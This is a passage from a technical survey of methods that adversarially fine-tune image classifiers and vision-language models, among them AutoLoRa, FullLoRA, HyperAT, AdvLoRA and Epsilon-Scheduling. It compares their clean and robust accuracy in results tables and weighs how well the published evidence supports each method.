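AutoLoRa computes clean predictions with the weights $\theta + BA$ and attacked predictions with $\theta$ alone. If $q$ and $p$ are the resulting class probabilities, the loss for a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ is

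$$L = -\lambda_1 \log q_y(x) - (1-\lambda_1)\log p_y(x') + \lambda_2\,\ell_{KL}\big(p(x'),\,q(x)\big),$$

where $\ell_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions. The clean term updates $A$, $B$ and the classifier head, but its gradient stops before it reaches the backbone. The backbone still learns about clean images indirectly, because the last term trains it to match the branch's clean predictions. This is distillation again, with a teacher that learns during training instead of a frozen copy. After training, the developer discards the branch.

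AutoLoRa replaces manual tuning of the loss weights with two schedules, $\lambda_1 = 1 - a$ and $\lambda_2 = 6a$, where $a$ is the branch's accuracy on clean training images. At 20% accuracy, the clean and adversarial label losses have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the matching term has a weight of 1.2. At 90%, the weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4. Training therefore emphasizes clean images early and relies more on the branch as its predictions improve.

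The learning rate starts at 0.01 and halves when robust accuracy on held-out images stops improving. Xu and colleagues adapted this rule from the step-size rule in AutoAttack. As printed, one condition counts the epochs in which robust accuracy fell, so the rule would halve the rate even during steady improvement. They presumably meant to count the epochs in which accuracy rose.

The main tests used ResNets robustly pretrained on ImageNet and perturbations of up to 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, each averaged over six datasets.

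| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with both objectives | 57.5 / 25.7 | 64.9 / 30.2 |
| TWINS | 60.5 / 26.3 | 67.1 / 30.7 |
| AutoLoRa | 59.8 / 27.5 | 66.9 / 31.9 |

AutoLoRa has about two points higher clean accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, but with ResNet-18 it has lower clean accuracy than TWINS on all six datasets. Its robust accuracy is about one point higher than that of TWINS, and it doesn't require a separate search for settings on each dataset.

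Replacing $a$ with $a^3$ in the schedule keeps the weight on clean images higher for longer, which would suit a developer who cares more about clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, this raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 62.10% to 64.80% and lowered its robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 32.71% to 31.08%. Both results are better than TWINS's (63.03% and 30.37%). But on CIFAR-10, the same change left AutoLoRa slightly behind TWINS on both measures.

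The low-rank branch's contribution is hard to determine. TWINS with the automatic learning rate gave results close to those with tuned settings, so the automatic schedule mainly reduces tuning. Measuring the branch's effect would require a run with the same loss weights in which the clean gradient also reaches the backbone.

AutoLoRa's clean accuracy also depends on how the model was pretrained. Starting from standard pretraining instead of robust pretraining at 4/255 lowered it from 62.10% to 56.36% on CIFAR-100, and from 48.72% to 26.54% on a much smaller set of texture photographs.

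### LoRA in more layers (FullLoRA)

Yuan and colleagues use low-rank matrices in the usual way, on transformers with standard ImageNet pretraining. LoRA normally changes only the attention modules and the small networks that follow them. FullLoRA also adds low-rank matrices to the patch embedding and the classifier head, and it normalizes the input to each one:

$$h = Wx + BA\,\mathrm{LN}(x).$$

LN is a layer normalization with its own learned scale and shift. Yuan and colleagues added it because these two parameters differed most between a ViT-B with standard training and one with adversarial training. The normalization prevents merging $BA$ into $W$ after training, but Yuan and colleagues found the extra computation negligible.

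The table compares ViT-B models trained at 8/255, with rank 32 for both low-rank methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For the earlier mixture test, the last column gives the robust accuracy of a random mixture of the clean-trained and fully fine-tuned models that has the same clean accuracy as FullLoRA.

| Dataset | Clean training | Full adversarial fine-tuning | LoRA | FullLoRA | Mixture, robust |
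|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.65 / 0 | 82.83 / 48.26 | 84.11 / 45.13 | 87.16 / 46.97 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.39 / 0 | 61.02 / 27.49 | 63.91 / 22.53 | 61.23 / 25.80 | 27.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 84.89 / 0 | 44.79 / 22.07 | 45.12 / 18.42 | 45.25 / 20.80 | 21.8 |
| Imagenette | 98.00 / 0 | 93.40 / 67.60 | 94.00 / 60.00 | 93.48 / 64.02 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet | 85.79 / 0 | 73.82 / 47.39 | 73.84 / 42.32 | 73.98 / 45.17 | 46.8 |

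Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On every dataset except CIFAR-10, FullLoRA's clean accuracy is within half a point of full fine-tuning, and its robust accuracy is lower than the mixture's. On TinyImageNet, adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by 40 points, and FullLoRA recovers only 0.5 of them. Its main benefit is that it trains about 5% as many parameters and takes about three-quarters of the time.

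FullLoRA's 4.3-point lead in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 may come from a weak baseline. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with the same type of model, dataset and budget. FullLoRA scored almost the same as before, with 87.62% clean and 47.14% robust accuracy, but full fine-tuning reached 87.22% and 48.55%, which reduces the lead to 0.4 points.

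Lv and colleagues also tested AutoLoRa on this model, where it reached 80.70% clean and 46.44% robust accuracy, both below full fine-tuning. AutoLoRa's schedules may not carry over well from ResNets to transformers.

### Several defences in one update (HyperAT)

Lv and colleagues' HyperAT combines four adversarial training defences, including standard adversarial training and TRADES. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, instead of learning a separate $A$ and $B$ for each defence and layer. The hypernetwork takes a code for the defence, the layer and the position within the layer, and outputs the matching low-rank matrices. For each batch, the algorithm picks one defence at random, generates that defence's attacks and updates the hypernetwork.

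After training, HyperAT averages the updates for the four defences. A variant, HyperAT+, learns how much weight to give each defence in each layer, using a few training images and a loss that includes clean accuracy. The table again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Full adversarial fine-tuning | HyperAT | HyperAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.22 / 48.55 | 85.54 / 50.29 | 85.96 / 50.47 |
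| CIFAR-100 | 65.43 / 25.90 | 66.04 / 27.22 | 65.33 / 27.58 |
| Imagenette | 87.89 / 60.42 | 88.23 / 65.10 | 90.62 / 65.89 |

At rank 16, HyperAT is more robust than full fine-tuning on all three datasets and has similar clean accuracy. At rank 32 on CIFAR-10, it beats full fine-tuning on both measures, with 87.83% clean and 50.51% robust accuracy.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low-rank training, because HyperAT uses four defences and each fully fine-tuned model uses one. HyperAT also trains 18.26 million parameters, about a fifth of the model and twice as many as FullLoRA in the same tests. Most of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial fine-tuning is still not recovered, since clean training reaches 97.52% on CIFAR-10 and 90.71% on CIFAR-100.

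### Starting from the pretrained weights (AdvLoRA)

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvLoRA, which changes how the two low-rank matrices are initialized. AdvLoRA groups the columns of a pretrained weight matrix $W$ into as many clusters as the rank. It builds the two matrices from the cluster centres and distances, then adjusts them until their product is close to $W$. It multiplies this product by a learned factor, initially 0.001, and adds the result to $W$, so the model still starts almost unchanged.

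The AdvLoRA paper tested its method on BLIP, a vision-language model, in tasks that match images to captions. The score is recall, the percentage of searches that find a correct match among the top results, averaged over both search directions (image to caption and caption to image) and three lengths of result list. Training and attacks used a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| Adversarial training of | Values trained | Clean | Attacked, COCO | Attacked, Flickr30k |
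|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 223 million | 71.65 | 73.65 | 76.02 |
| Added linear layer | 0.5 million | 80.86 | 58.40 | 68.55 |
| LoRA | 2.8 million | 80.02 | 57.71 | 76.82 |
| AdvLoRA | 2.8 million | 79.92 | 76.12 | 78.75 |

The reported clean score is about eight points higher for low-rank training than for full fine-tuning, but the full fine-tuning score is doubtful. Ji and colleagues attribute the clean results to Flickr30k in one place and to COCO in another, and on either dataset the fully trained model would do better on attacked images than on clean ones.

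LoRA's results on COCO show how a model can keep clean accuracy without becoming more robust. Its recall under attack was 58.44 after training on clean images and 57.71 after training on attacked images, so adversarial training did not make it more robust. Ji and colleagues list one learning rate for each dataset, not one for each method, and a rate that suits full fine-tuning may be too low for LoRA. AdvLoRA has nearly the same clean score as LoRA and is much more robust, so it is better evidence that adversarial fine-tuning can preserve clean accuracy. It does not beat every baseline on clean data, though Ji and colleagues claim it does.

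### Learning from a few images per class

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) applies LoRA to CLIP using at most 16 labelled images per class. The method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, adds low-rank matrices to all the weight matrices of both encoders and alternates between updating the attack and updating these matrices. The paper proves that training converges under certain assumptions, but the proof does not cover how much clean accuracy the model keeps.

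The next table compares LoRA trained on clean images with AdvCLIP-LoRA in its strongest attack setting. Both use CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, and the figures are averages over ImageNet, Caltech101, Food101 and a texture dataset.

| Images per class | Clean training, clean (%) | AdvCLIP-LoRA, clean (%) | AdvCLIP-LoRA, under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1 | 56.8 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 78.4 | 75.8 | 61.1 |
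| 16 | 81.6 | 78.5 | 67.6 |

With one image per class, training on attacked images lowers clean accuracy by 19 points, even though the update has the same rank as with 16 images. With four images per class, the drop is less than three points. A low-rank update evidently doesn't protect the model when there are too few training images to show which features matter.

The small losses with more data may partly reflect weak attacks. As Ghiasvand and colleagues write the algorithm, all images in a batch share one perturbation, which is easier to resist than a separate perturbation for each image. In testing, several models scored higher under PGD than under FGSM, the single-step attack. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, AdvCLIP-LoRA scored 57.56% under PGD and 54.71% under FGSM. If both attacks used the same budget, PGD must have missed adversarial examples that FGSM found.

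### Why visual prompts can cost more

The visual prompts that Wang and colleagues tested alongside PMG-AFT are stronger evidence that training few parameters does not necessarily limit the damage to clean accuracy. Each prompt consists of 150,528 pixel values, which are added to every image, and some extra input tokens. The encoder's tens of millions of weights stay frozen. The table compares clean accuracy after training with TeCoA's loss on TinyImageNet.

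| Test dataset | Original CLIP | Full fine-tuning | Visual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 datasets | 59.98 | 46.99 | 28.50 |
| TinyImageNet (used for training) | 56.03 | 48.83 | 44.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.52 | 66.79 | 53.51 |
| Food101 | 75.00 | 52.81 | 15.85 |
| Stanford Cars | 55.27 | 37.89 | 3.32 |

The prompt did almost as well as full fine-tuning on TinyImageNet but far worse on other datasets. It also added little robustness, with an average accuracy under PGD-10 of 18.27%, compared with 26.96% for full fine-tuning and 17.38% for undefended CLIP.

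Wang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the smaller number of trained parameters. That may explain the weak defence, but it does not by itself explain why clean accuracy fell so far below the untouched model's. A more likely reason is that a prompt adds the same pattern to every input, whether the photograph shows a cat, a car or food, while a low-rank update leaves some directions in each layer unchanged.

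A prompt that adds only two numbers to every image embedding can change the model's answer. Suppose it adds (0, 0.3). The embedding of the earlier cat photograph moves from (0.960, 0.280) to (0.960, 0.580). Its similarity to "cat" drops to 0.856 and its similarity to "dog" rises to 0.995, so the model's answer changes from "cat" to "dog".

Prompts are also poorly suited to making an encoder robust. If the encoder were linear, with $\phi(x) = Wx$, a prompt $v$ would have no effect on how far an attack $\delta$ moves the embedding:

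$$\phi(x+v+\delta) - \phi(x+v) = W\delta.$$

A real encoder is nonlinear, so a prompt can reduce its sensitivity, but perhaps only by pushing its activations far from their usual values. This shift could work for the training images but ruin the features that other datasets need. The learning rate of 40 for prompts, compared with 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, may have made the shift even larger.

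### When a small update is enough

In Yuan and colleagues' results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, smaller updates mostly preserve less clean accuracy, which suggests that restricting the update does not by itself preserve it. Aurora, in the second row, is another method that builds weight updates from small factors.

| What training changes | Values trained (millions) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
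|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and shift of layer normalizations | 0.04 | 35.64 | 20.97 |
| Aurora | 0.09 | 76.09 | 39.87 |
| FullLoRA, rank 8 | 1.27 | 84.52 | 45.10 |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.85 | 87.12 | 46.94 |
| FullLoRA, rank 64 | 9.62 | 86.82 | 47.12 |
| All weights | 85.15 | 82.83 | 48.26 |

Clean accuracy rises by more than 50 points between the smallest update and rank 32. This backbone had standard pretraining, so it needed substantial changes to become robust. With too few trainable parameters, training could apparently reduce the loss on attacked images only through crude changes that also hurt accuracy on clean ones. Training only the patch embedding did little better, with 41.14% clean accuracy, so choosing an early layer isn't enough. Clean accuracy barely changes between ranks 32 and 64, then drops by four points with full fine-tuning. Lv and colleagues' stronger baseline suggests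 that better settings can avoid most of that drop.

A small update is more likely to preserve accuracy when the backbone is already robust on similar images, because less needs to change. On standard backbones, accuracy in some few-parameter RoLI runs stayed close to chance even on clean images. In other cases, as with LoRA on BLIP, the model keeps its clean accuracy because training has barely improved its robustness. A developer can tell this apart from real preservation by comparing the model's robust accuracy with that of the same model trained only on clean images.

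## Raising the perturbation gradually from a standard backbone (Epsilon-Scheduling)

Training every weight of a standard backbone on attacked images can fail too. Ngnawé and colleagues (ICLR 2026) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on photographs of 100 aircraft variants. With the perturbation limit fixed at 4/255, clean accuracy ended at 3.1%. Raising the limit gradually from zero to 4/255 brought it to 81.7%.

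Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned two standard backbones, a ViT-B and a Swin, on five datasets. Clean accuracy fell well below that of the same backbones fine-tuned without attacks, an extreme case of suboptimal transfer. The drop was up to 14% at a perturbation size of 1/255 and at least 10% at 4/255.

The drop was smaller on Caltech-256, whose objects vary widely, than on Aircraft, whose classes look very similar. Difficulty also depends on the backbone. At 4/255, Swin scored higher on the bird photographs in CUB200 (72.3%) than on Stanford Dogs (61.9%), while ViT-B scored higher on dogs (56.4%, against 42.8% on birds).

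### A late start

In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With a fixed perturbation budget, it can stay near chance for much of the training. Ngnawé and colleagues count the epochs until validation accuracy passes 5%. With a budget of 4/255 and 50 epochs of training, this took about 10 epochs on Caltech-256, 25 on Stanford Cars and more than 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets caused longer delays, and the length of the delay had a correlation of over 90% with the severity of the loss.

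A late start could well limit the final accuracy, because the learning rate follows a cosine curve. If the rate falls to zero at epoch 50, a model that begins to learn at epoch 30 has 20 epochs left and starts them at about a third of the peak rate.

However, the correlation can't establish this, because a larger budget also makes the task harder in other ways and so could cause both the delay and the low final accuracy. Part of the correlation also comes from how the delay is measured, since a model that never passes 5% has both the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy.

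### Why a large budget can stall learning

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a similar problem in adversarial training from scratch, where large perturbation budgets make it hard for a network to leave a poor starting region. It also proves that a linear model trained with a large enough budget becomes a constant classifier, which ignores its input.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is 0.02 for every cat and −0.02 for every dog, and the model multiplies it by a weight $w$ and answers "cat" if the result is positive. An attacker who can move the feature by $\varepsilon$ reduces the score in favour of the correct class, for a positive weight, to

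$$(0.02-\varepsilon)\,w.$$

With a budget of 0.01, the score is $0.01w$, so training can lower the loss by increasing the weight $w$. With a budget of 0.03, the score is $-0.01w$, so any positive weight makes every attacked answer wrong, and a negative weight is worse. The loss is therefore lowest when the weight is zero, which means the model has learned nothing.

A new head on a standard backbone may begin in much the same position, because attacks change the backbone's features so much that ignoring them is the quickest way to reduce the loss. This fits what Ngnawé and colleagues observed for Swin on Cars at 4/255. For the first 20 epochs, the adversarial loss hardly fell and the clean loss stayed almost equal to it, as expected if the model gives nearly the same output for every image. Unlike the linear model, a deep network can leave this position by learning more robust features, but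 the loss provides little guidance for learning them while the head ignores the backbone's features.

Training at a smaller perturbation budget first can help. On CIFAR-10, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) made training at 16/255 and 32/255 possible by starting from weights adversarially trained at 8/255. Starting from weights from standard training did not help. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) also uses half the intended budget for its first epochs.

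### The schedule

Epsilon-Scheduling applies this idea to fine-tuning and starts with no perturbation at all. For a target budget $\varepsilon_g$, the budget in epoch $t$ is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < T_1,\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & \text{if } T_1 \le t < T_2,\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & \text{if } t \ge T_2. \end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$. With a target of 4/255, the budget is still zero at epoch 12, reaches 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and stays at 4/255 from epoch 37 to the end. The method adds no loss terms or frozen copies of the model. A developer can skip the attack in the first 12 epochs, which would save roughly a fifth of the computation.

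The schedule's settings are based on how quickly Swin learned Aircraft without attacks and on the average delay with a fixed perturbation budget, and they are the same for every backbone and dataset. An automatic version waits until clean validation accuracy levels off, then raises the budget until the last epoch. It kept almost the same clean accuracy as the original schedule but was less robust, probably because it spends almost no time at the full budget. On Cars at 4/255, a standard ConvNeXt reached 89.0% clean and 50.3% robust accuracy with the automatic version, compared with 88.9% and 57.7% with the original schedule.

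### Testing the cause by changing the schedule

Ngnawé and colleagues also varied $T_1$ and $T_2$. These experiments are better evidence of cause than the correlation is, because they change the training directly. The table shows results for Swin on Cars with a target of 4/255.

| $T_1$ (rise begins) | $T_2$ (full budget) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2 | 31.9 |
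| 0 | 12 | 67.7 | 40.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2 | 29.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The gradual rise in the perturbation budget seems to matter more than the initial clean phase. When the budget jumped straight to 4/255 after 12 epochs of clean training, accuracy collapsed and did not recover in the remaining 38 epochs, even though the model had already learned the task. The late start was therefore not the whole problem. When the budget rose steadily from the first epoch to the last, with no clean phase, accuracy on clean images was almost as high as with the full schedule.

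The order of the budgets also matters. In another experiment, each epoch used a random budget between zero and the target. The budgets averaged half the target, as in the main schedule. On Aircraft at 4/255, Swin reached 73.8% clean accuracy with the schedule but only 30.1% with random budgets, probably because large budgets could occur early in training.

Together, these results support the view that strong attacks do the most damage before the model has gained some robustness, but they don't show how much harm the delay in learning causes. Researchers could measure this by extending the fixed-budget runs so that every model trains for the same number of epochs, at the same learning rates, after it starts to learn. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open what else might cause suboptimal transfer.

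### Results for six backbones

The main experiments cover 30 combinations of backbone and dataset at each budget. The table lists clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under ten steps of APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, both averaged over the five datasets.

| Backbone | Fixed, 4/255 | Schedule, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Schedule, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 37.3 / 16.9 | 71.0 / 22.7 | 15.6 / 5.8 | 63.9 / 11.6 |
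| Swin | 56.4 / 32.1 | 79.8 / 39.5 | 35.6 / 14.2 | 72.6 / 22.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 61.1 / 37.6 | 84.1 / 45.7 | 19.8 / 9.6 | 79.0 / 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3 / 17.0 | 67.8 / 20.1 | 22.9 / 8.8 | 55.6 / 10.5 |
| CLIP ViT | 12.7 / 5.7 | 73.8 / 39.1 | 8.6 / 3.1 | 68.6 / 24.9 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1 / 14.4 | 80.7 / 49.1 | 14.0 / 7.4 | 76.4 / 32.2 |

The schedule raises clean accuracy over fixed-budget training in all 60 comparisons. Averaged across backbones and datasets, clean accuracy rises from 38.2% to 76.2% at 4/255 and from 19.4% to 69.3% at 8/255. These comparisons don't measure how much clean accuracy is still lost relative to fine-tuning without attacks.

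The schedule helps most where a fixed budget fails outright. On Aircraft at 4/255, all six backbones scored below 9% with a fixed budget and between 53.1% and 81.7% with the schedule. CLIP's ConvNeXt gained the most, and its robust accuracy rose from 2.5% to 50.7%. On Imagenette, Swin reached 97.2% clean accuracy with a fixed budget of 4/255, and the schedule raised it only to 98.6%.

Robust accuracy was lower with the schedule in nine of the 30 comparisons at 4/255, including four of the six backbones on Dogs. At 8/255, the published results show three such cases, although the paper's text reports two.

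The largest drop in robust accuracy was for ConvNeXt on Dogs at 4/255, from 31.6% to 26.3%, while clean accuracy rose from 68.9% to 78.4%. This is still a good tradeoff by the earlier mixture test. If a developer kept the fixed-budget model and sent a random 31% of images to a second model with perfect clean accuracy and no robustness, clean accuracy would match the schedule's, but robust accuracy would fall to 22.0%.

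Ten-step APGD is a fairly short attack, but AutoAttack gave similar results where Ngnawé and colleagues tried it. For scheduled Swin models on Cars and Aircraft, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points more than APGD did. They did not run it on the CLIP backbones, which gained the most from scheduling.

### How strong the fixed-budget baseline is

Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule. This could favour the fixed budget, but they limited each search to 30 minutes, while a single training run took from 15 minutes to an hour. A better search might have found settings that avoid some of the failures.

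Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this matters. They fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 with a fixed budget of 8/255 as a baseline for their work on TWINS. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Training of a standard ResNet-50 | Caltech-256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, Ngnawé and colleagues | 53.6 / 26.8 | 30.9 / 8.3 | 27.1 / 7.0 |
| Schedule, Ngnawé and colleagues | 67.6 / 23.0 | 59.5 / 8.7 | 50.9 / 6.9 |
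| Fixed, Liu and colleagues | 64.7 / 39.9 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 42.0 / 13.3 |

Against Liu and colleagues' baseline, the schedule's average lead in clean accuracy shrinks from 22 points to 6, and its robust accuracy is only about half the baseline's. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues used a different optimizer, trained for 60 epochs instead of 50, tested with PGD-10 and had far more training images for Caltech-256. But a fixed budget can evidently work much better on this backbone than it does in the first row. Running the schedule with their settings would show how much of its benefit remains.

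### Expected robustness

Reporting accuracy only at zero and at the target budget hides what happens in between. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore propose expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets $b$ from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}(b)\,db.$$

They estimate the integral from the accuracy at each step of 1/255, giving the two endpoints half weight. The table shows this calculation for two models, using invented accuracies in percent.

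| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 66 | 50 | 36 | 26 | 51.25 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 32 | 50.25 |

Model A's expected robustness is (40 + 66 + 50 + 36 + 13)/4 = 51.25. This is higher than model B's, even though model B is six points more accurate at 4/255.

A defender who expects attacks at the full budget should choose model B, because an attacker with that budget has no reason to use less. The uniform average suits a defender who considers every attack budget up to 4/255 equally likely. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a defender can choose another distribution, and putting all the weight on the target budget gives ordinary robust accuracy.

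In many systems, it is more realistic to assume that most images are clean and that attackers perturb the rest by the full budget. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average of clean and robust accuracy. For ConvNeXt on Dogs, the scheduled model has higher overall accuracy if attackers alter fewer than about 64% of the images.

The schedule improved expected robustness in all 60 comparisons. But expected robustness is an average that includes clean accuracy and accuracy at small budgets, so it can rise even when protection against the strongest attack falls. This happened with ConvNeXt on Dogs, where expected robustness rose from 50.6% to 53.2%. The measure is therefore more useful alongside robust accuracy at the target budget than in place of it.

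### Whether robust pretraining is still necessary

Liu and colleagues called robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness", and Hua and colleagues also argued that it was necessary. Liu and colleagues' results showed a clear advantage for robust pretraining, but standard backbones still achieved some robustness. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.4% with robust pretraining and 39.9% without it.

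Ngnawé and colleagues tested both kinds of backbone with and without the schedule. The table compares ConvNeXt models at 4/255, again with clean accuracy first.

| Pretraining | Budget | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ImageNet | Fixed | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 |
| Standard, ImageNet | Schedule | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
| CLIP | Schedule | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
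| Robust, ImageNet | Fixed | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |
| Robust, ImageNet | Schedule | 80.2 / 49.7 | 87.9 / 66.9 | 88.4 / 63.9 |

Robust pretraining is not necessary for high clean accuracy. With the schedule, the standard ImageNet backbone matches or beats the clean accuracy of the robust one trained with a fixed perturbation budget on all three datasets. However, the standard backbone had more pretraining data, including the much larger ImageNet-22k.

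Robust pretraining still mostly gives higher robust accuracy. The robust backbone with a fixed budget leads the scheduled standard one by 24 points on Aircraft, 6 on Caltech-256 and 11 on Cars. The clearest exception is also on Cars, where the scheduled CLIP backbone has higher clean and robust accuracy than the robust backbone. CLIP was pretrained on about two billion web images and may have learned more about cars from them, so this result does not show that standard pretraining would do better with the same data.

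A developer who already has a robust backbone needs the schedule less. On Caltech-256, the schedule raises clean accuracy by 2.7 points with almost no loss of robustness. On Aircraft, it raises clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowers robust accuracy by 12.3 points.

The claim is best supported when the backbone stays frozen during fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues' adversarial probes on standard backbones had almost no robustness, and a schedule cannot make frozen features more robust.

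*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model that learns a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. With standard pretraining, this model cannot reach optimal robustness even with unlimited data. Adversarial pretraining makes optimal robustness possible but may lower clean accuracy, even when data is unlimited.

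Methods such as LoRA, which fall between freezing the backbone and fully fine-tuning it, performed poorly on standard backbones when Hua and colleagues used a fixed perturbation budget. Ngnawé and colleagues applied their schedule only to full fine-tuning, so it is not yet clear whether raising the perturbation gradually would help these methods too.

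## Which standard pretraining gives the best starting point

Public repositories offer the same architecture with several kinds of pretraining, so a developer who fine-tunes a standard backbone has to choose among them. In one benchmark, this choice alone changed the final score of a ViT-B by more than 30 points.

### What each kind of pretraining rewards

Supervised pretraining trains a network to predict human labels, usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k or the roughly 22,000 classes of ImageNet-22k. The learned features separate those classes well but can discard details that the labels don't require. For example, a network trained to label all airliners as "airliner" may not retain the details that distinguish one variant from another.

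DINO trains without labels. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Contrastive methods also bring the features of two views of one photograph together, but they push those of different photographs apart. Both approaches make features stable under cropping and colour changes, but not under changes chosen to cause mistakes.

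A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct their pixels from the rest. Its features must hold a lot of visual detail, but its training doesn't arrange them so that a linear head can tell classes apart. CLIP learns features that help match images with their captions, and web captions may name a specific car model or aircraft.

None of these objectives penalizes features for changing a lot when the pixels change slightly. Robustness therefore has to come mainly from fine-tuning, which pretraining can only make easier or harder.

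### A benchmark of 40 backbones

In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned 40 backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters. Twenty-six had supervised pretraining, in one or several steps, and five had robust pretraining. The other nine were one DINO model, one masked autoencoder, two EVA-02 models trained on masked images, three CLIP models and two CLIP models trained further on ImageNet labels.

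The six datasets were Aircraft, Caltech101, Flowers, Stanford Cars, Oxford Pets and Land Use, a set of aerial photographs. All are small, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. Heuillet and colleagues trained every backbone in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. They ran each method with two losses, classic adversarial training and TRADES, and set the weight of the KL penalty in TRADES to 1.

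The training attacks for both losses used ten steps of APGD with a perturbation size of up to 4/255. Each combination had its own search over learning rates and weight decay, with a limit of 140 minutes.

The tests covered clean images, images with common corruptions such as noise or snow, and adversarial attacks. Each attack had a limit on the change to each pixel value (the usual 4/255), the Euclidean length of the perturbation, or the sum of its absolute changes.

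The paper ranks backbones by the sum of their accuracies across six datasets and five kinds of image, so the ranking can't show which pretraining preserves the most clean accuracy. Dividing a sum by 30 gives an average accuracy, but clean images count for only a fifth of it. An average of 50% could mean 85% on clean images, 75% on corrupted ones and 30% under each of the three attacks, or it could mean 70%, 60% and 40%. The separate accuracies are only in the project's code repository.

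The attacks may also have been weaker than standard AutoAttack. Heuillet and colleagues describe rotating through the possible perturbations from one test image to the next. If they ran only one of AutoAttack's four attacks on each image, every reported robust accuracy would be too high.

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt-B with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k did best, averaging 66.0% with TRADES. The same architecture with CLIP pretraining came second, with 64.7%. Heuillet and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often do best. CLIP had the highest average of any pretraining type, but all three CLIP backbones were large, while the supervised group included many small ones.

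### Separating the objective from the data and architecture

The fairest comparison of the pretraining objectives uses three ViT-B models that were all pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives their averages in percent, converted from the published totals, along with those of three other ViT-B models pretrained on more data. LAION-2B is a collection of about two billion web images with text.

| ViT-B pretraining | Full, TRADES | Full, classic | Probe, TRADES | Probe, classic |
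|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 41.7 | 37.7 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| MAE, ImageNet-1k | 36.4 | 35.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| DINO, ImageNet-1k | 17.8 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22k | 30.7 | 29.1 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 42.8 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 12.8 |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-1k labels | 50.8 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

After full fine-tuning, supervised pretraining beats the masked autoencoder by 2 to 5 points, and both are far ahead of DINO. This comparison uses only one model per objective. The 7,200 published measurements are exactly five for each of the 1,440 combinations, so there are no repeated runs from which to estimate how much results vary by chance.

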